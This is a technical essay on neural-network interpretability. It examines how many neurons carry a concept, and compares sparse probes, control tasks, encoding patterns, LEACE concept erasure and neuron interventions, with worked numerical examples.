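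| Network | Concept | Accuracy with all neurons | Neurons kept | Accuracy with those neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 453 | 92.6% |
| A | War train | 97.2% | 4 | 99.3% |
| A | Empty train | 99.4% | 2 | 99.4% |
| A | Has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 4 | 99.3% |
| B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 2,374 | 96.3% |
| B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 1,107 | 94.3% |
| B | Long train | 96.7% | 534 | 97.0% |
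| B | Freight train | 95.2% | 1,247 | 94.9% |
| C | Has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 519 | 95.0% |
| C | Rural train | 98.2% | 7 | 99.2% |
| C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 14 | 97.5% |
| C | Has a long wagon | 98.1% | 12 | 98.1% |

On average, the procedure kept 5 per cent of the neurons, but it kept 14 or fewer for six concepts and at least 453 for the other six. A concept's place in the rules doesn't explain this difference. Type A means "war train or empty train" and type B means "passenger train or long freight train", so empty trains and passenger trains are each one of two alternatives in a rule. Yet two neurons were enough for empty trains in network A, while the procedure kept 1,107 for passenger trains in network B.

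For some concepts, mapping networks became more accurate after most of their inputs were removed. With only 800 examples and more than 10,000 inputs, a mapping network can easily fit chance patterns in neurons unrelated to the concept. A better choice of inputs may raise a probe's accuracy, so that accuracy is closer to a lower limit on how readable a concept is.

The small counts in the table are more informative than the large ones. If a mapping network reads "empty train" from two neurons with 99.4 per cent accuracy, then two are enough for that accuracy. But the count of 2,374 for "has a freight wagon" doesn't show that so many are needed, and 50 might do almost as well. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give no formal guarantee about the set that Input Reduce returns, and the procedure ranks accuracy above size. With 200 validation images, a set of 2,374 neurons beats a set of 50 if it classifies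 one more image correctly. The search also never retests a neuron it has dropped, even if that neuron would be useful in combination with neurons from an earlier layer. And if the counts are averages over 20 repetitions, as the accuracies are, a few runs that kept thousands of neurons could produce a figure like 453.

### Probes with at most k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited how many neurons a probe could use and varied that limit, rather than searching for one best set. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that gives a non-zero weight to at most $k$ neurons, where a neuron is one MLP activation taken just after the nonlinearity. They looked for more than 100 features of text in seven Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and are small by current standards.

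Trying every set of neurons is out of the question. One layer of the Pythia model with a billion parameters has 8,192 MLP neurons, which form about 92 billion different sets of three. The simplest shortcut gives each neuron $j$ a score,

$$s_j = \left| \text{mean activation with the concept} - \text{mean activation without it} \right|$$

and keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. Gurnee and colleagues add two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats until $k$ are left. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that provably finds the best set, but is practical only for small $k$.

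Both methods first discard neurons with a low $s_j$, so the set they find is the best only among the neurons that remain, and a discarded neuron may have been useful in combination with another. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of 1 if a picture shows stripes and 1 if it shows a mane, while a second neuron's activation is 1 if the picture shows a mane and 0 otherwise. If manes are equally common with and without stripes, the second neuron has $s_j = 0$ for stripes. But subtracting its activation from the first neuron's identifies stripes perfectly. If half of the pictures show stripes and half show manes, the first neuron alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

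Probes improve with $k$ much faster for some concepts than for others. One neuron was enough to recognise French text, another code in the programming language Go, and another documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. These matches are inexact, since the French neuron also responds to French names in texts in other languages, and many of the neurons for code don't respond to comments inside the code.

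Gurnee and colleagues needed three neurons to identify the phrase "social security". Each neuron responds more to the whole phrase than to either word in other phrases, but it also responds to unrelated phrases, some of them even more strongly. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They also plotted the error of probes for such compound words against $k$, the number of neurons in the probe. The error fell steadily as $k$ increased and then levelled off, and they take the value of $k$ where it levelled off as a possible sign of how many neurons the model uses.

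Probes with few neurons did poorly at telling false statements from true ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent on the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detects a general response to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

The number of neurons also depends on the negative examples. The compound-word probes had to distinguish each full phrase from phrases that shared one of its words. Many single neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, and only a much wider sample of text revealed what else activated them. Another neuron detected scientific paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles detected, and its maximum is 1.) But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity. The rest came from section headings, which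 were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

Accuracy can jump between $k = 1$ and $k = 3$ even if the neurons don't overlap in what they encode. To recognise a living female soccer player, a probe might combine one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, each with a single meaning.

### What work on newer models adds

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies sparse probing to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, programming code and toxicity. (A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer.) The MLPs in these models multiply two numbers to produce each activation, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, whereas Pythia's activations barely go below zero. The paper therefore treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate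 features. Neuron counts from Pythia don't carry over directly to such models, because the same neuron could signal one concept when positive and another when negative.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines a claim that a few MLP neurons can be used to detect when a language model is making up an answer. Sparse probes did detect this in Gemma 3 4B and its medical relative MedGemma 4B, on three sets of questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma correlated above 0.7 with other features, and the selection was only moderately stable when the researchers resampled the data. The concept could be read from a few neurons, but there was little reason to single out those particular ones as hallucination neurons.

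Given this instability, a neuron's apparent response may be partly noise. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures how much, using neurons' activations in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B without training a probe. To study the "for" loop, for instance, Wilam generates one set of prompts in which "for" opens a loop and another in which the word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code, measures its response to the loop and not just to the word. Wilam then generates both sets again with different surrounding code to see how much that number varies by chance. The method doesn't determine how many neurons carry a concept, because its cutoff, the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest responses, is a convention.

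### When the probe does the work

A layer's activations often preserve much of the input, so a powerful probe may be able to compute a concept that the layer doesn't represent. Gurnee and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which GPT-3 is trained as a probe on the raw word representations that enter a model. It could detect almost any feature, whether or not the model represents it. Even a linear probe can combine features. If one neuron is 1 for red shapes and another is 1 for triangles, a probe that checks whether their sum exceeds 1.5 detects red triangles perfectly, although nothing in the layer represents the combination.

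Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied probes that read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

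| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is barely more accurate on parts of speech than the linear one, but it is far better at memorising. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Training on fewer examples also helped, but dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

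Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer looks better because individual words are easier to recognise there. When they put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word representations, the linear probe still scored 96.3 per cent, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on what ELMo learned about context.

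The mapping networks for trains were small and had only 800 training examples. Both choices made Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes more selective. But their control task doesn't transfer directly, because words recur in new sentences and train images don't. A version for trains would have to attach random labels to something that does recur, such as each combination of wheel size and wagon spacing. The irrelevant concepts provide a rougher check. If the mapping networks could learn any visual concept by themselves, they should also have learned to detect open roofs.

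Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes in general. But low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe must learn random labels without help from the model.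 This seems right, since a layer that identifies each word clearly already supplies most of the information the control task requires.

Researchers can compute a probe's direction as a difference of averages on data separate from the examples they score it on. For such directions, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions. The two controls' scores differed more in spread than in average, so the paper compares each result with the spread of its control. A ten-point gap, for example, means little if the scores of random directions often differ by ten points.

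### Readable but perhaps unused

Neither high accuracy nor high selectivity shows that the network uses a concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a probe with few neurons gives a more reliable signal of whether a concept is explicitly represented and used. The claim about representation is reasonable, because such a probe has little capacity to construct the concept itself. But it doesn't follow that the network uses the concept, because the output may not depend even on a neuron that encodes it perfectly.

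The same gap appears in the train experiments. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite combined the mapping networks' readings with the ontology's rules to justify the main networks' answers, for example "this is type B because it is a long train and a freight train". For 85.5 to 94.2 per cent of images, depending on the network, every justification relied only on correctly read concepts. This shows that the readings fit the picture, but not that the network reached its answer that way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the justifications plausible accounts of how the network might have decided. Their later injection experiments on trains tested this by changing the activations.

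Gurnee and colleagues checked some of their neurons this way. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised the model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. They also removed individual neurons from which probes could read a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. This had very little effect on the models' answers to questions about those facts. Either the models had already computed the fact in an earlier layer, or other neurons carried it too.

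## Why a good detector does not identify every neuron that carries the concept

Gurnee and colleagues' last result makes sense because a few neurons can be enough to detect a concept but not to change it. Neurons outside the set may carry the concept just as well, and some neurons inside it may not carry it at all. Even if every neuron in the set carries the concept, later layers may depend on other neurons.

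### A hundred noisy copies

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and half of the inputs contain the concept. Each neuron's activation averages 1 on inputs with the concept and 0 on inputs without it, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across neurons. A threshold of 0.5 on a single neuron classifies 69 per cent of all inputs correctly.

The best way to read several of these neurons is to add them up. With $k$ neurons, the concept raises the sum by $k$, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{k}$, because independent errors partly cancel. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the accuracy is

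$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 neurons this is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7 per cent. Most researchers would be happy with that and stop. But the other 84 neurons, read without those 16, make only about two errors in a million inputs. The choice of these 16 was also arbitrary, since any other 16 would have done equally well.

Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up all 100 activations and responds when the total exceeds 50. We take an input without the concept and set the 16 neurons to 1, their average value when the concept is present. The expected total rises from 0 to 16, compared with 100 for a typical input with the concept. With this change, the unit responds to about one in 10,000 inputs that lack the concept. Setting the 16 neurons to 0 on an input with the concept also rarely changes the unit's response, because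 the other 84 activations still add up to about 84.

Setting the 16 neurons to larger values can make up for leaving the others unchanged. Each would need a value of about 3.1 to bring the expected total to the midpoint of 50, and even then the unit would respond only half the time. This combination of values is also far from anything the network normally computes, because its sum of 50 is 8.5 standard deviations above the usual sum for inputs with the concept. With ordinary values, we would have to set 63 neurons to make the unit respond to 98 per cent of inputs. So in this layer, changing the concept takes about four times as many neurons as detecting it with similar accuracy.

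In a contrasting layer, one neuron carries the concept and the other 99 are pure noise. That neuron's average activation is 4 higher when the concept is present, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. A probe on it is also 97.7 per cent accurate, but no probe can read the concept from the rest of the layer. Setting the one neuron to 4 gives every neuron the average value it has when the concept is present. The small probe is equally accurate in both layers, and the difference shows up only when someone trains a second probe on the neurons that the first one left out.

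That second probe takes little compute and shows whether the other neurons also encode the concept, but not whether the network uses them. If the later unit added up only the 16 selected neurons, changing those 16 would be enough, however well the other 84 encoded the concept.

### Neurons that only cancel noise

Neurons in a real layer usually share some of their noise, and a good detector takes advantage of this. Let $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $n$ be noise, and suppose that two neurons have the activations

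$$x_1 = c + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best detector is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $c$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so ranking neurons by the size of their weights makes both seem equally important. But the second neuron's activations have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. The probe uses it to subtract noise from the first neuron. Setting the second neuron to its "present" value would not help change the concept, because that value is the same as its "absent" value.

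In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example to warn neuroscientists about classifiers trained on brain recordings. In such a recording, the first channel might pick up a brain signal together with the patient's heartbeat, and the second only the heartbeat. A surgeon who relied on the classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue that supports it.

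An empty channel can get the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, the averages of the two classes are 3 apart in the first channel and identical in the second, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. With the paper's numbers, the first channel alone would sort 93 per cent of cases correctly, and the weighted combination 99 per cent. Both weights are positive here, but the empty neuron's weight in the first example was negative, so the sign of a weight doesn't show how a neuron responds to the concept either.

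The opposite mistake is to give no weight to a neuron that carries the concept. If two neurons always have the same activation, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same predictions. A sparse probe limited to one neuron has to drop one of them. An L1 penalty is the same for all three solutions, since the absolute weights add up to 1 in each, so training may arbitrarily put all the weight on one neuron. An L2 penalty is lower when the neurons share the weight, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$.

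In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani and colleagues (2020) combine the L1 and L2 penalties in an elastic net, so that their probes can keep groups of neurons as well as single ones. They found that some word classes, such as verbs, were spread over many neurons, while others, such as interjections, were concentrated in fewer. These counts are more meaningful than those from an L1 penalty alone, but they can still include neurons that get weight only because they cancel noise.

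### From weights to the encoding pattern

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of model. A backward model computes the concept from the activations, as a probe does. A forward model describes how the activations vary with the concept. A researcher who wants to know which neurons carry the concept needs the forward model, and for a linear probe she can compute it from the weights. If the probe's output is $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, the encoding pattern is

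$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much neurons $i$ and $j$ vary together. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by the weights gives each neuron's covariance with the probe's output. A neuron that only helps the probe subtract noise doesn't rise or fall with the output, so its entry is zero.

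In the two-neuron example, let the noise have a variance of 1 and let half of the inputs have the concept, which gives $c$ a variance of 0.25. Then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the output is also 0.25, so the pattern is (1, 0), which means the concept raises the first neuron's activation by 1 and does not change the second's. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but neurons rarely meet both conditions.

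The correction is now routine in neuroscience. Haufe and colleagues treat the sign of each entry in its output as meaningful, but *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the correction to magnetic recordings of brain activity, uses only the size of each entry, on the grounds that the sign can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes are labelled. Adding a concept to a network requires the sign, because it determines whether to raise or lower a neuron's activation.

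The difference between weights and pattern also matters for TCAV, which uses the weights as its concept direction. Suppose the later layers compute the class score $x_1 + 2x_2$. Adding the concept raises $x_1$ by 1 and doesn't affect $x_2$, so it raises the score by 1. But the CAV is (1, −1), scaled to length 1, and the sensitivity along it is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

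The sign is wrong for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1. Collecting more examples wouldn't help, because the CAV is already the best possible detector. The sensitivity along the pattern (1, 0) is 1, as it should be.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues therefore propose, in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), using the pattern itself as the CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, they prove that fitting the forward model directly to the labels gives the difference between the average activations of the two example sets. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 1,000 makes its component of this pattern-based CAV 1,000 times larger too. A classifier without a weight penalty, however, needs only a thousandth of the previous weight on that neuron to make the same predictions, so its direction turns away from the neuron in which the concept now has the largest effect.

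Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on pictures in which they could control the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on the computer-drawn birds of the FunnyBirds dataset. They then found each concept's true direction by comparing activations for the same picture with and without the concept. The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, on all three datasets. As expected, the usual CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for applications that only need to detect a concept.

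The choice of CAV also affected TCAV scores. Each class of bird had one defining part, such as a particular wing, and the other parts varied at random, so a network that classified the birds had to use the defining parts. The score along the concept's true direction should therefore be far from 0.5. In the networks VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme score possible, while the usual CAVs understated the effect. In ResNet18, both kinds gave the most extreme score.

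Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV to try to stop them relying on the timestamps. In VGG16, the timestamp accounted for 62 per cent of the total importance of the pixels before the correction, 54 to 60 per cent after correction with the usual CAVs, and 26 per cent with the pattern-based one. In ResNet18, accuracy on pictures with an added timestamp rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, and to at most 60 per cent with the others. But the pattern-based correction also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84 to 76 per cent, which suggests it removed something useful along with the timestamp.

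The pattern can't correct a poor choice of examples, such as striped animals that all stand on grass. Pahde and colleagues' argument that noise doesn't affect the pattern holds only if the noise is independent of the concept. In this case the grass is not independent of the stripes, and Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

### Removing a concept from the whole layer

If many neurons carry a concept, a researcher can try to remove it from all of them at once. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation in every coordinate. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the probe's output, as the usual ones are.

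In one half of the proof, all the classes have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so its average output is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, giving that output for every input results in a loss no higher than the probe's. The other half shows that if the averages differ, some linear probe achieves a lower loss than any constant guess.

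Many transformations make the averages equal, including setting every neuron to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, in terms of the average squared distance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two classes' average activations and $\mu$ the overall average. For a concept that is either present or absent, and if no neuron is an exact linear combination of the others, the formula reduces to

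$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot \delta}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

LEACE thus combines both vectors from the previous example: it uses the detector's weights $w$ to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern $\delta$. With $x_1 = c + n$ and $x_2 = n$, this changes the first neuron's value to $n + 0.5$ and leaves the second unchanged.

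For such a concept, LEACE removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Strictly, this is one direction after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. But one direction can involve any number of neurons, and LEACE changes every neuron for which $\delta$ is not zero. In the layer with 100 noisy copies, it changes all 100, lowering each by 0.5 on average when the concept is present and raising each by 0.5 on average when it is absent.

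An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the part of the activations that lies along its weights, and repeats the process on what is left. The two-neuron example shows why this can take many rounds. The first classifier has weights (1, −1), and removing that direction replaces both activations with their average, $n + c/2$. The second neuron, which did not carry the concept before, now carries half of it, and a new probe on either neuron is about 60 per cent accurate. The next round removes the remaining direction, along with everything else that the two neurons encoded.

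Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE on parts of speech in BERT, a language model whose layers represent each word by 768 numbers. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common of the 18 tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Removal damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. LEACE's result is more credible evidence of where BERT uses parts of speech, since removing nearly half of a layer's dimensions, as INLP did, would damage almost any ability.

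Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to the input of every layer in larger models, fitting each layer's correction after applying the corrections to earlier layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly readable information about parts of speech, though how much is harder to say. Another method, which also makes the averages equal but ignores correlations between neurons, raised the error to 3.24, and they conclude that it would have exaggerated the effect.

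### What may remain after the averages match

Even with this guarantee, a linear classifier may still detect the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can rank inputs with the concept above inputs without it even when the averages are equal. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 0 without the concept. With the concept, it is 1 on nine inputs out of ten and −9 on the tenth. The average is 0 in both cases, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a threshold of 0.5 detects 90 per cent of the inputs with the concept, with no false alarms.

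Equal averages over all inputs also don't imply equal averages within every group. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the typical difference between men and women in a profession classifier's success rate fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the altered representations, the difference rose to 0.158, although no linear probe could beat a constant guess about gender over all the biographies. The difference probably rose because gender was still readable within individual professions, such as among the nurses or the surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this by requiring equal averages within each group of the task.

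Nonlinear probes may recover much more. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present when they have the same sign. Each neuron's average activation is 0 with and without the concept, so the encoding pattern is (0, 0) and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two activations is always 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and a nonlinear layer can compute that product. A complete list of the neurons whose averages differ would therefore miss both neurons that carry the concept.

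Belrose and colleagues chose linear erasure partly because other research suggests that networks often encode features linearly. They suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a layer could encode the concept like an encrypted message. This worst case is theoretical, and their experiments give no evidence that it occurs in language models. However, Belrose and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

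### Rankings tested by changing the neurons

How much the gap between reading and changing matters in practice is an empirical question, and Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested it directly. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers with which a layer represents a word. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

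- The linear ranking uses the size of a linear probe's weights.
- The Gaussian ranking starts with the most informative neuron and keeps adding whichever neuron most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
- The mean-difference ranking uses the difference between a neuron's average activations for different values of the attribute, such as past and present tense, and needs no probe.

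Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by training the same kind of probe that produced it on its top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov also paired probes with rankings from other methods, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with its own ranking reversed, than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. A high score could therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. The Gaussian probe was also less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its success came from memorising words. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, so its largest weights did not reliably identify the few neurons it could use best. The mean-difference ranking gave decent accuracy but usually came last.

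Antverg and Belinkov then set neurons to zero. In most cases they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's output. After they removed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Part of this tolerance may come from later layers compensating for the missing neurons, but spare copies of the information in other neurons would produce it too.

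Moving the neurons towards another value of the attribute worked better. If $q_j$ is neuron $j$'s average for the current value, such as present tense, and $q'_j$ its average for the new one, they replaced the activation $x_j$ with

$$x_j + \alpha_j\,(q'_j - q_j)$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ fell from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. A factor of 1 would move a neuron by the ordinary difference between the two values, so the top neurons moved much further than that. Smaller factors changed the attribute less often, as one would expect if many unselected neurons still encoded the old value.

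A change counted as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
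| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

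The mean-difference ranking, usually the worst for probing, had the highest success rate in five of the nine cases and never needed more neurons than the others. The Gaussian ranking was the best for reading an attribute from a few neurons but never the best for changing it. The linear ranking did better than the mean-difference ranking on English tense and about as well in XLM-R, a second multilingual model.

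The comparison also somewhat favours mean differences. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the mean-difference ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it makes larger changes with the same number of neurons. Moving every selected set by the same total distance would better test whether the ranking finds neurons the model uses more or just neurons that the intervention moves further. The failure of the Gaussian ranking still shows that neurons can be excellent for reading an attribute but of limited use for changing it.

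Even the better interventions had side effects. When Antverg and Belinkov moved the top 50 neurons in layer 2's mean-difference ranking for Spanish gender, the model made errors on 49 per cent of words. On 37 per cent of words, it predicted the right word with the wrong gender, as intended. It made other kinds of errors on the remaining 12 per cent. Their explanation is that the ranking also selects neurons that the model uses for other attributes.

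## What decides whether a concept lies in one neuron or many

A neuron can encode several attributes, as Antverg and Belinkov suspected. One that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Other neurons, like the French neuron in Pythia, come close to having a single meaning. The kind of neuron a layer contains depends on the layer's architecture, how many concepts it has to store, and how the network learned them.

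### Layers whose axes mean something

Rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the output unchanged, as in the argument about TCAV, but only if nothing happens to the activations in between. Suppose the layer applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. The ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes are therefore no longer interchangeable with other directions.

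*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. Neurons in convolutional layers form one, as do neurons in the MLPs of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If a neuron carries a single concept, the ReLU can cut off weak evidence for that concept without affecting other concepts. This favors aligning concepts with neurons during training, though other pressures can outweigh it.

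A transformer's residual stream lacks this incentive. The stream is a list of numbers for each word, and every attention head and MLP reads from it and adds to it through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation of its coordinates. We would therefore expect a concept to spread over all $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each. The 768 numbers per word that Antverg and Belinkov studied in M-BERT are coordinates of this kind, so the architecture gave little reason to expect tense or gender to sit on a few of them.

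In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below -6, far outside the usual range. After a random rotation of the activations, the distribution looked as expected if no axis were special.

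The layer's normalisation step and rounding errors didn't explain the outliers. Transformers also don't need the outliers to perform well, since models trained with random rotations built into the residual stream did just as well without them. The remaining candidate explanation is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah call this conclusion provisional. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, explains that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model as without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. An outlier coordinate needn't stand for any human concept.

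### Two early measurements in image networks

Researchers measured how closely neurons align with concepts before this theory existed. In the two best-known studies, a neuron is a whole channel of a convolutional layer, which applies one detector at every position in the image.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with 1,197 visual concepts, most of which people had marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole dataset. They then enlarged its map of activations to the size of the image and marked the region above that level. The neuron's score for a concept is

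$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the marked region and the concept's region}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

with both counts summed over the images. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar. If the two regions cover 1,000 pixels each, 80 shared pixels are enough. But the resulting labels made sense to people. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels for neurons that they considered interpretable, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans.

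To test whether concepts align with single neurons more than with other directions, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of that layer in a network trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The next layer could undo the rotation, so usefulness for classification does not explain the alignment. The result contradicts an earlier claim that random combinations of neurons are just as interpretable as single ones.

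However, a detector under this definition may still miss most examples of its concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer for each concept and compared it with the best single neuron. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best neuron for 76 per cent of concepts at marking the concept's region in a picture, and for 88 per cent at deciding whether the picture contained the concept. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects. In many pictures of dogs, the best single neuron for "dog" marked no part of the dog.

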